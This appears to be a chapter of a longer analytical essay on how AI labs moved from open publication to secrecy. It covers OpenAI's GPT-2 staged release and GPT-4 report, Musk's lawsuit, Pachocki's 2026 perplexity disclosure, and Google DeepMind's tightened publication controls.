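Three weeks after the announcement, Sutskever was treating openness as a way to hire people, though outsiders had good reason to think that OpenAI valued it for its own sake. The recruiting reason for openness would lapse once OpenAI could attract people in other ways, such as by offering scarce computing power and the best models to work on.

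The email deserves limited weight because one founder wrote it quickly to another and OpenAI had adopted no policy. It was not purely cynical, since Sutskever's reason for sharing less later was the danger that Alexander had described. Musk's one-word reply shows that he heard early on that OpenAI might stop sharing its science and that he did not object in that reply, but it is weak evidence of what he thought he was agreeing to.

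### The Charter's publishing clause

OpenAI published a milder version of this forecast in April 2018 in its Charter, a short statement of principles. It wrote that it was publishing most of its AI research but expected that safety and security concerns "will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important as that happened.

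Anyone who joined or funded OpenAI after that date had fair warning that it expected to publish less. The clause gave only safety and security as reasons, and did not mention competition. But OpenAI did not say how serious a concern had to be, or name anyone outside the company who would judge. If it withheld a paper, a reader of the Charter could not tell whether the clause applied.

In the Charter, OpenAI also declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", said that it expected to need "substantial resources", and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders (Euronews, 2026). According to a timeline that OpenAI published during its dispute with Musk, he told the other founders in December 2018 to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it". In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company inside the non-profit that could take investors' money and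 pay them a capped return, and Microsoft invested that year. From then on OpenAI had a commercial reason for secrecy, which the Charter had not mentioned.

OpenAI stopped publishing its methods gradually. In 2019 it initially withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model, citing misuse. In 2020 it withheld the weights of its next model, GPT-3, but published a paper giving the model's size, the dimensions of its network and the mixture of texts it was trained on. In 2022 it also explained in detail how it used human ratings to train models to follow instructions. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* dates the secrecy about training procedures from GPT-3, which seems too early given these disclosures. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 with a blog post and no paper of its own.

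### What OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report

The clear break came in March 2023 with the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 was a Transformer, like its predecessors, and that it was trained on public and licensed data to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), then trained further using human feedback. The report runs to nearly a hundred pages but gives almost no other details about how OpenAI built the model.

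| | GPT-3 paper, 2020 | GPT-4 report, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 175 billion parameters | withheld |
| Network design | layers and dimensions listed | general type only |
| Training data | sources and proportions | "public" and "licensed", no list |
| Training compute | given | withheld |
| Hardware | type of chip named | withheld |
| Test results | extensive | extensive, including professional exams |
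| Risks | a discussion in the paper | a long system card |

Most of those pages cover what the model could do and how it could go wrong. OpenAI also showed that it had predicted GPT-4's final training error from much smaller models, some trained with ten thousand times less computing. This was useful to rivals planning expensive training runs because it showed that such forecasts were possible, but OpenAI did not explain the infrastructure that made them reliable.

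OpenAI justified the omissions in the GPT-4 Technical Report by citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It also planned to give further technical details to outside parties who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

Sutskever defended the decision to James Vincent of The Verge that month. He said OpenAI had been "flat out" wrong to share its research openly. If AI was going to become extremely powerful, he argued, open-sourcing it was a bad idea, and he expected everyone to find this obvious within a few years. This is hard to reconcile with his 2016 email, which called sharing everything the right strategy for the time being and predicted that it would end. Perhaps he had come to regret publishing the early papers, or he may have meant that OpenAI's mistake was presenting openness as a principle,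 more than the publishing itself.

### Competition or safety?

Outsiders cannot learn much about OpenAI's motives from its decision to withhold GPT-4's design, because both of its reasons, competition and safety, called for withholding it. The two reasons also overlap. In Sutskever's version of Alexander's argument, the danger of publishing a method is that someone unscrupulous with a huge amount of hardware will read it. By 2023 most of the organisations with that much hardware were large technology companies and well-funded AI labs, and many of them were OpenAI's competitors. A lab might hide a training method from Google either to protect its revenue or to avoid a reckless race, and its behaviour would look the same.

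Knowing how many parameters GPT-4 has would not help anyone write malware, but a rival could use the number to plan its own model, and a regulator could use the compute figure to judge which other developers were close behind. Withholding these two figures fits a concern about competition better than one about misuse, though it could still serve safety by slowing rivals. The motive for withholding the training method is less clear, because the method would help a careless developer and a commercial rival about equally. Copyright may be another reason to withhold the training data, since a company that expects lawsuits has a reason to keep its data secret even without rivals or fear of misuse. When Vincent asked whether OpenAI could state definitively that the data contained no pirated material, Sutskever did not answer.

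Whom a lab shows its methods to in private can also help explain why it withholds them from the public. A lab that mainly fears misuse loses little by showing them to a safety regulator or an auditor bound to confidentiality. OpenAI promised something similar for GPT-4, so outsiders could reasonably ask whom it briefed and what those people advised. Timing reveals less than it seems to, because secrecy loses most of its commercial and safety value once someone else has published an equivalent method. A lab that still says nothing after that probably has another reason, perhaps a legal one.

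The most direct evidence comes from Sutskever, who told Vincent that safety was "not yet as salient" a reason as competition, though he expected that to change as models grew more powerful. There is reason to believe him, since safety would have been the more flattering explanation. His account also means that OpenAI's main reason for withholding GPT-4's methods was one it had not listed in the Charter.

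Better evidence would come from a case in which the two motives conflict because publishing would make AI safer but also help rivals. GPT-4 was not such a case by OpenAI's own account, but the company faced one in November 2026.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. In February 2023 he tweeted that OpenAI had become a "closed source, maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft", and in 2024 he took his complaint to court. OpenAI responded by releasing old emails, including the exchange about being less open. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reported that, according to these emails, Musk had accepted that OpenAI would not always share the science behind its advances.

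By the time of the trial, in Oakland in spring 2026, the case was about money and corporate structure. Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million, claimed that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by turning a non-profit into a business, and that Microsoft had helped. Goldman (2026) explained in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the judge and jury had to decide whether the founders' communications had created such a trust, and then whether a later restructuring had violated it. Publishing came up mainly as evidence. techyes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* describes OpenAI's lawyer confronting Musk with his "yup" and asking whether Musk's own company, xAI, had open-sourced its advanced Grok models. Musk answered that it had not, but would.

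On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors found unanimously, after about two hours, that Musk had sued too late. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives the cut-off dates for the three claims as August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict as the court's own and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

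The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise. According to 许's legal commentary on the case, the verdict form began with the time limit, and jurors who found a claim too late had to skip the questions about whether OpenAI had done anything wrong. Even if Musk had won completely, the court might not have ruled on the promise to publish, because a judge could have found the restructuring unlawful without considering whether researchers were free to publish.

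Musk said he would appeal, and on 19 May he asked for a separate final judgment so that he could do so immediately. When 许 wrote, some time after 10 August, the judge had not granted the request and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. Musk's antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still before the court, which had also appointed a mediator.

### The principles of April 2026

The day before the trial began, OpenAI published a new statement of its aims. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) listed democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He did not commit to publishing research, repeat the Charter's promise to share work on safety, policy and standards, or explain what had happened to the earlier commitments on publishing. He promised transparency only about "when, how, and why our operating principles change".

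The founders' hope of spreading AI widely survived. Altman wrote that either a handful of companies would control superintelligence or people would hold that power in a decentralized way, and that OpenAI wanted to put truly general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible". It would do this by selling easy-to-use products and building enough data centres to make them cheap. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that he wrote about access for users, rather than a range of competing providers, as the alternative to concentrated power.

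This is close to Sutskever's view ten years earlier that everyone should share in the benefits of AI but that the science need not be shared. It also develops Musk's argument in a way that a critic of method papers would prefer, since far more people can use a chatbot than can train one. But users who depend on OpenAI for access have much less independence than Altman offered in 2015, because OpenAI can raise the price, change the model or close their accounts. Someone who knows how to build the system, and can afford to, doesn't face those risks.

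### Publishing a number to support a limit

Seven months later, OpenAI faced a conflict between safety and competition. On 22 November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal record of progress in pretraining, a model's initial training on text. He conceded in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that this gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that frontier labs usually guard such data as trade secrets.

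The measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts the next token of text it has not seen before. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible token. Take the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, take the logarithm, reverse the sign, and average over the whole text:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(actual token)

A lower score is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score ln 2, or about 0.69. Assuming Pachocki used natural logarithms, as is usual, his figures convert into the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that a model assigned to the right token.

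| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | unknown |

These small steps compound. Over 100 tokens, the difference between 0.91 and 0.76 means the later model assigns the true text about three million times the probability that GPT-4 does.

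Pachocki wanted developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measures, that none of them would pass until they had reached a concrete safety milestone, such as a better way of monitoring models' reasoning. Labs can't keep such an agreement if they hide their progress, because none of them could tell whether the others were complying. Safety is therefore a reason for labs to disclose their progress in this case, though it is usually given as a reason to withhold research.

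Pachocki's reasons for urgency resemble the two conditions in Alexander's essay. AI had begun to help design OpenAI's own models, and Pachocki thought a sudden run of pretraining advances could conceivably come as early as 2027. He doubted that work on alignment and monitoring would move quickly enough to make that safe. From those conditions, Alexander had concluded in 2015 that AI research should not be open. Pachocki published a measurement but withheld the methods. Alexander's argument does not count against this, because a careless developer cannot build anything from a score. Kokotajlo had proposed a similar compromise, in which the public knows what the latest systems can do and outside scientists can study them and criticise the case for their safety, but terrorists cannot get the weights.

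The new figures were part of a series of disclosures that autumn. In September, The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* had reported on an earlier essay by Pachocki and a second post released the same day. In that post, OpenAI disclosed that its research organisation was using 3.1 days of AI agents' work for every day of human work.

Rivals learned from the new disclosure that OpenAI's progress had accelerated steeply in 2026. Pachocki attributed this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, without explaining what the research had found. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Nathan Calvin's argument that if OpenAI was willing to release the numbers, they could not be very sensitive commercially. A chart of rapid improvement may even have helped OpenAI, which was moving towards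 a stock-market listing. The essay is therefore real but modest evidence that safety can outweigh competition at OpenAI. Publishing the method behind the acceleration would have hurt OpenAI's competitive position far more, but on Alexander's reasoning it would also have been dangerous, so the fact that OpenAI didn't publish it proves little about motive.

The figures are also hard for anyone else to check. OpenAI measured perplexity on its own internal code. Keeping that code private helps keep it out of training data, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the test. Microsoft was an exception because it had access to the test set and used the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. With OpenAI's permission, it reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. Most other labs' scores would not be comparable even if they published them. A model trained on less code would do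 worse on this test even if it were equally capable in general, as Pachocki acknowledged when he called code a poor guide to the abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

A limit based on perplexity alone would miss a lot of progress. Pachocki conceded that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. The published chart supports this. As thezvi pointed out, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although GPT-5.2 came nearly three years later and was far more capable. This is presumably why Pachocki also wanted other measurements. He did not name a first limit or a date, as PYMNTS noted in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

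His proposal also depends on other labs publishing their own numbers. Microsoft quickly did so, and several commentators called on Anthropic to follow. But Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public, and thezvi thought securities law might make it risky to release such figures before the company's quiet period ended on 14 December.

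## GPT-2: a language model released in stages, 2019

OpenAI predicted in its 2018 Charter that safety concerns would lead it to publish less. It first did so on 14 February 2019, when it announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version. Over the next nine months it released GPT-2 in four sizes, smallest first, and looked for signs of harm before each new release. This approach is known as staged release.

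OpenAI trained GPT-2 on text from 8 million web pages to predict the next word. The model could continue an opening sentence for a page or more in a similar style. It was largely a bigger version of OpenAI's previous model, with more than ten times as many parameters. It made odd mistakes, such as describing fires burning under water. Even on familiar subjects, only about half of its attempts were reasonable.

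OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, fake or automate abusive posts, and produce spam and phishing messages. People already did all of this by hand, but OpenAI feared the model would make it much cheaper. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

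### Four sizes in nine months

Whittlestone and Ovadya's three choices (what to release, when, and to whom) describe OpenAI's policy for GPT-2 well. OpenAI published a paper on the model immediately but held back the larger versions. As Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, larger models tend to write more coherently, so OpenAI could learn from the weaker ones before deciding whether to release the stronger ones.

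| 2019 | Model released | Released with it | Still withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | paper, code for generating text | three larger models, training code, training data |
| May | 355 million | sample outputs from all four models, part of the training data, a simple detector | two larger models, most of the data |
| August | 774 million | first version of the report, template agreement for sharing models | largest model, most of the data |
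| November | 1.5 billion | stronger detector, updated report | most of the data |

(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.) Synced (2019) reported the final release on 5 November.

According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), the delay was meant to allow time for testing the model for bias, preparing for misuse, and letting society get used to large language models.

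OpenAI also gave four universities early access to the larger models. Cornell studied whether people believed the text, and the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied detection. Under the standard agreement, a partner had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds, but it would decide what counted as a safety ground. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that auditors can report unflattering findings without fear of losing access.

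### What OpenAI and its partners measured

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain ran the Cornell studies. In an early one, a person generated articles and picked out good ones, as a propagandist might. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that 72% of one group of readers found these articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles.

Hand-picking takes labour, though, and OpenAI mainly feared cheap text in bulk. Kreps and McCain therefore ran a second study without it. Each of the three larger models wrote 300 stories from the first sentence of a Times article about the seizure of a North Korean ship. A program stripped out stray advertisements and similar clutter. For each model, 200 people recruited online read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10:

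- 355 million parameters: 6.07
- 774 million parameters: 6.72
- 1.5 billion parameters: 6.91

The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant. Many readers could not follow the logic of their story, and one complained about a history in which the United States and North Korea had fought two nuclear wars. Even so, none of them said they thought a machine had written it. Readers who noticed mistakes often explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

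In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI cited the small gap between 6.72 and 6.91 as a reason to release the largest model. That is a fair argument about the last step, but the comparison was with a model OpenAI had already released. A lab that always reasons this way could release a very dangerous system in a series of small steps. The study also used a single opening sentence and did not test whether the stories changed anyone's mind.

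Detectors gave less reassurance. OpenAI tested its first, simple detector on an even mix of human and GPT-2 text, so guessing would score 50%. The detector was right 88% of the time for the smallest model but only 74% for the largest. Its accuracy on the largest rose to 93% when GPT-2 was limited to the 40 most likely options for each word, but an attacker doesn't have to use that setting. After OpenAI trained GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews, the original detector's accuracy fell to 76%. By November, a stronger detector reached about 95% on the largest model.

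OpenAI thought a detector in real use would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 1% of them machine-written, and its detector is 95% accurate on both kinds. It would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also wrongly flag 49,500 human-written ones, about five for every machine-written post it caught. At 99.9% accuracy, it would catch 9,990 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 990 human-written ones. OpenAI concluded that websites would also need human judgment and other clues, such as how many accounts share an IP address.

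The Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing, and it produced propaganda that broadly fitted each ideology. This showed that misuse was possible. To see whether it was happening, OpenAI monitored online forums known for disinformation and hate. It found some people discussing misuse, mostly with little technical understanding, but no one writing the code to carry it out. These discussions had declined by mid-May.

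In November, OpenAI concluded that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Solaiman and colleagues admitted that this kind of monitoring would probably miss states and sophisticated criminals, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. The public also did not yet have OpenAI's largest model, so nine months of monitoring could reveal little about how people would misuse it.

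### Outsiders rebuild the model

OpenAI knew from the start that other researchers could copy GPT-2, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to gain time for discussion. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, estimated that anyone could train the full model in a month for about $50,000 in rented computing, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. He expected a copy to take at least a couple of months.

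In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling, released a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and collected web pages by following OpenAI's description. Google donated the computing, which would have cost about $50,000. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most tests. They argued that if two beginners could do this, many others could too, and that defenders needed such models to recognise machine-written text.

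OpenAI had withheld its own dataset, so other researchers built on the students' substitute. In 2023 people were still downloading the students' dataset nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, had tried earlier. He also used free computing from Google and spent about 200 hours and €600–800 of his own money. Leahy (2019) announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would release his model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He kept to this plan after an hour's conversation with OpenAI's researchers, but decided against the release after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI.

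*The hacker learns to trust*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes Leahy's reasons. He still stood by most of his case for releasing GPT-2. But he expected someone eventually to build something truly dangerous, and by then researchers would need to be used to delaying a release without fear of ridicule. If they ignored one another's safety concerns, they would all end up racing.

By then it was also known that his copy did not work well. Leahy's *Addendum* reports that it had a perplexity of 109.47 on one standard test, compared with 8.63 for OpenAI's model (lower is better, and these scores, unlike Pachocki's, are not logarithms). He thought the copy was probably worse than the smallest GPT-2, although it might save someone else some computing. Commenters on LessWrong called his restraint symbolic, and it had almost no direct effect on safety, but it shows that an outsider who disagreed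 with a lab's decision could still be persuaded to respect it.

By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. OpenAI conceded in its report that it could no longer rely on secrecy, because it had already described the model and released smaller ones. Publishing the paper in February was therefore its most consequential decision, since withholding the weights after that could only delay anyone determined to copy the model.

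### Does publishing help attackers or defenders more?

People arguing over GPT-2 drew heavily on the example of computer security, where researchers usually publish the software flaws they find. Gokaslan complained that those researchers often wait only about a month to publish, while OpenAI was taking several. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI by saying that such models were not dangerous. When his own team released one, he said they were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness.

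Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, doubted that the comparison held. They proposed a way to judge whether publishing a piece of research would do more to help people misuse it or to help others stop them. Their method covers only deliberate misuse, so it leaves out other benefits of publishing, such as faster science.

How much publication helps attackers depends first on whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. A government planning a disinformation campaign might well have built its own GPT-2, but most spammers could not have. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against looking only at the most capable attackers, since publication helps less capable ones more.

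To use published research, attackers must also notice it, understand it, and find most of what they need in it. GPT-2's paper was useful only to people who could train a model, while the weights let almost any programmer generate text. Even with the weights, it was difficult in 2019 to generate convincing messages reliably without a person checking them. Publication therefore most helps people who are skilled enough to use the research but could not have produced it. Defensive research can also help attackers. The Grover team found that if it discarded every article its detector caught, the remaining articles were harder to detect.

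Defenders may also have the knowledge already. For GPT-2, many of the defenders were companies such as Facebook, which employed many AI researchers. Publication can still alert people to a threat and draw more of them to work on it. OpenAI's announcement did that without the full model, and its May release of sample outputs gave researchers material for building detectors before they had the larger models' weights. Some defensive work, including Middlebury's tests with extremist writing, needed the weights, and OpenAI arranged private access for it.

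The last two factors are whether a good defence exists and whether it can spread. For machine-written text, neither condition held. GPT-2's output could mislead people because they tend to trust fluent writing, and no software update can fix that habit. Detectors made too many mistakes to work alone, and every website would have had to install one. Warning the public to trust less of what it reads may also lead people to stop believing true reports.

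A flaw in a web browser differs on almost every factor. Attackers have a fair chance of finding it themselves, since software has a steady supply of flaws and finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. The browser's maker needs to know exactly where the flaw is, and can often fix it completely within weeks. Automatic updates then deliver the fix to most users. One factor against publishing is that even unskilled attackers can sometimes use published attack code. Researchers therefore usually tell the maker before the public, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Once the fix is out, publishing does little harm and teaches other programmers to avoid the mistake.

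OpenAI had no one to warn in the way that a researcher who finds a browser flaw can warn the browser's maker. The Partnership on AI, a group of companies, academics and civil society organisations, raises the same problem with realistic fake video. Such video exploits a weakness in human vision, so it is unclear whom to notify, and anyone can claim to be working on a defence.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research would do more to help misuse than to prevent it, and that this would happen more often in AI than in computer security. Their argument depends partly on telling researchers to ignore the possibility that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and to ask instead what rule they would want the whole field to follow. Critics of OpenAI could dispute this approach. It is sensible for setting a norm, because otherwise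 every lab could justify publishing by saying that another lab soon will, but it overstates what a single lab achieves by waiting. OpenAI kept its largest model private for nine months, but the public had a comparable one after about six.

### Hype or useful practice?

According to Howard, most academic researchers in the field reacted badly to the announcement. They thought GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it to make it seem special. John Thickstun's more recent *Be skeptical of OpenAI's rogue hacker agent story* opens with GPT-2 as an example of a general complaint that investors take OpenAI's talk of danger as a sign that its technology is powerful.

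OpenAI stood to gain from attention, since it was hiring and, a month later, set up a company that could take investors' money. But it also spent nine months collecting and publishing evidence, much of which made its original fear look exaggerated, and a company interested only in publicity would have had little reason to do that.

The complaint that outsiders could not check the model is stronger. Until November, only partners chosen by OpenAI could examine the full version. Gokaslan and colleagues tried several times, without success, to ask GPT-2's makers how they had evaluated it. Howard also pointed out that withholding the model would hurt small organisations most because they, unlike a foreign government, could not spend $100,000 to reproduce it. He saw the value of a warning period but feared that the public would have fewer defences and less understanding of the threat, and he did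 not reach a verdict.

Defenders of the decision can accept that GPT-2 was fairly harmless and still think the staged release was worthwhile. OpenAI learned how hard it was to negotiate access agreements and to find out what other labs were doing. It also published a release plan and kept to it. Larger models had come out elsewhere by November, but OpenAI still completed the planned stages so that others would have a full example to study.

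In April 2026, Sam Altman wrote in OpenAI's principles that the fear about GPT-2 was obviously "a misplaced worry" in retrospect, but that it had led the company to iterative deployment, which he counts among the most important things it has worked out. Under this strategy, OpenAI releases successively more capable systems so that society can adapt to each. Jack Clark, who worked on GPT-2's release and later co-founded Anthropic, is less dismissive of the original fear. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes his comparison with financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but badly wrong about when. Clark added that this is a serious problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify present policy.

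Clark's interpretation fits the evidence better. The experiments showed that people believed machine-written news and that detectors could not reliably catch it, so the worry had a basis. OpenAI was wrong mainly about how soon a model would be reliable enough to be worth misusing. Waiting did the company little harm, but secrecy could not have lasted. By 2024 a former Tesla AI director had reproduced GPT-2 in 24 hours for $672 (Tom's Hardware, *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*).

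### What became of the new norms

Several other groups tried a similar approach. The Grover team at first gave its largest model only to researchers who asked. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before releasing the weights, but someone leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). A lab that shares weights with outsiders has to trust every recipient not to leak them. In 2026 OpenAI practices staged release mainly as iterative deployment, a way of introducing products that doesn't require it to ever publish how a system works.

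OpenAI began working with the Partnership on AI on publication norms in June 2019. The Partnership later issued six recommendations for individual researchers, leaders of research organisations, and conferences and journals. It also described alternatives to a fixed sequence of releases, such as setting a date in advance or waiting until another group is about to publish similar work. The Partnership saw that a company might use "responsible publication" as a cover for protecting its intellectual property. Its recommendations are voluntary, so in 2026 they still offer little protection against that.

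The NeurIPS conference went further and began to require authors to discuss the possible social effects of their work, good and bad. In 2021 it made this requirement part of a longer checklist. The rule applies only to submitted papers, so it does not cover the methods that frontier labs now keep to themselves. It also requires a judgment that many authors are not trained to make, as the Partnership noted.

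Researchers were open to some restraint. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 524 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences. Of these, 59% supported review before publication for work with some chance of causing harm. While 84% thought researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22% thought they must always share the trained model.

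Only 17% of the people invited responded, in September and October 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding its largest GPT-2 model. The results therefore record opinion during the GPT-2 debate and are a poor guide to what researchers think in 2026. They do suggest that OpenAI's GPT-2 policy broke less with the field's norms than its angry critics implied, because OpenAI published the method and held back the model. With GPT-4, OpenAI withheld most of the method as well.

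## Google: delayed papers and AlphaFold 3

OpenAI kept the design of GPT-4 secret in 2023 but said that the model was a transformer, a type of network that Google researchers had invented and described in a public paper six years earlier. Google has since made its researchers wait longer and get more approvals before they publish. In 2024 it also withheld the code for AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of molecules, although it had released the code for AlphaFold 2.

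### The transformer paper

In June 2017, eight Google researchers published *Attention Is All You Need*, a paper about machine translation. The leading translation systems of the time read sentences word by word. Each step depended on the previous one, so extra chips did little to speed up training. The paper introduced the transformer, which can process all the words of a training sentence at once.

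For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To update a word, it compares that word's query with the key of every word in the sentence, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) × V

Here d is the length of each key, and dividing by the square root of d keeps the scores from growing too large. Softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. Suppose a sentence contains the word "it", which scores 2 against "cat" and 0 against "mat" after the division. If we ignore all other words, softmax gives "cat" a weight of e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88, and "mat" about 0.12. The updated numbers for "it" then come mostly from "cat".

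A competent rival could rebuild the system from the paper. The researchers listed the number and size of the layers and the training settings, used public collections of translated sentences, and released their code. They trained their largest model in three and a half days on eight Nvidia chips. OpenAI built its first GPT model on the design a year later and kept using it. Google also used the design, including in its search engine.

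After ChatGPT's success in late 2022, people at Google worried that the company's papers had helped OpenAI develop the chatbot, according to FOX Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. Mora reports in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* that a Google researcher later told the Financial Times they could not imagine the company publishing the transformer work now.

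"Attention Is All You Need" helped Google's rivals, but it probably doesn't explain how they got ahead. Google had the same design, and more computing power than OpenAI, for the five years between the paper and ChatGPT. OpenAI was faster to train very large models on general text and then offer one to the public. Google had itself benefited from open research, because researchers in Montreal had published the basic idea of attention in 2014.

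Secrecy might not have lasted long either, since all eight researchers had left Google by 2023. One of them, Noam Shazeer, returned in 2024 and helped lead Gemini, Google's main family of models. Nolan reports that Shazeer left for OpenAI in June 2026, the same week that John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold 2, left for Anthropic.

### Products first, papers later

In February 2023, Jeff Dean, Google's longtime head of AI, told his staff to hold off on sharing their work outside the company. Until then, he had run his department like a university, and it had published nearly 500 studies since 2019, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. Under the new policy, researchers could publish a finding only after Google had a chance to use it in its products. FOX Business reports that Google also sped up its product launches.

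This policy is a compromise between publishing immediately and keeping a method secret, and it partly answers Arrow's objection that firms have little reason to pay for discoveries they give away. In the earlier $100 million example, a lab that uses the method before publishing it breaks even if its head start brings in an extra $60 million, and the other labs still get their savings later. The policy's weakness is that it sets no deadline, so a finding that never goes into a product, such as evidence that a popular technique doesn't work, could wait indefinitely.

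In April 2025, the Financial Times reported tighter controls on publishing research at Google DeepMind. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals. Mora says the delays applied to papers on generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) that the company considered "strategic". Three former DeepMind scientists said the company was reluctant to release work that might help competitors or make Gemini look weak beside OpenAI's GPT-4.

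ZDNet Korea's *제미나이 비판도 금지?* ("Is even criticising Gemini banned?") describes two papers that DeepMind reportedly held back. One found that Gemini performed worse than GPT-4. The other analysed a security weakness in OpenAI's technology, and people inside DeepMind feared publishing it would look like retaliation. Insiders also said it had become practically impossible to publish on generative AI, and that some researchers had left over the restrictions.

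DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers and contributed to the major conferences. It said that when its security research finds a problem, it gives the affected company a chance to fix it before publishing, and that it had published some papers this way. More generally, it defended the changes as a balance between advancing research and protecting its competitive interests.

The report is based on accounts from seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Seven accounts can't show how a rule affects a whole laboratory, and those who left over it have a grievance. But DeepMind defended tighter controls instead of denying them, so the main uncertainty is how widely it applies them.

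The two papers are better evidence of motive than OpenAI's silence on GPT-4. Coordinated disclosure is a good reason to delay a paper on a rival's security flaw, but not to block it once the rival has had time to respond. A comparison with GPT-4 that is unfavourable to Gemini is of almost no use to criminals and contains no method for competitors to copy. If DeepMind held that paper back for the reason its former staff gave, it was protecting Gemini's reputation.

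### Policy and leadership in late 2026

There is no public sign that Google has withdrawn the 2025 controls. In August 2026 it moved 90 people who assess the risks of its models out of DeepMind into the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Their work includes checking whether Gemini could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Helen King, who leads the team, said publishing its research externally would remain important and have support, according to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026) ("Google moves its AI risk assessment team out of DeepMind"). Several team members feared for their independence. Their new division also manages Google's relations with governments, which could make it awkward to publish an alarming result.

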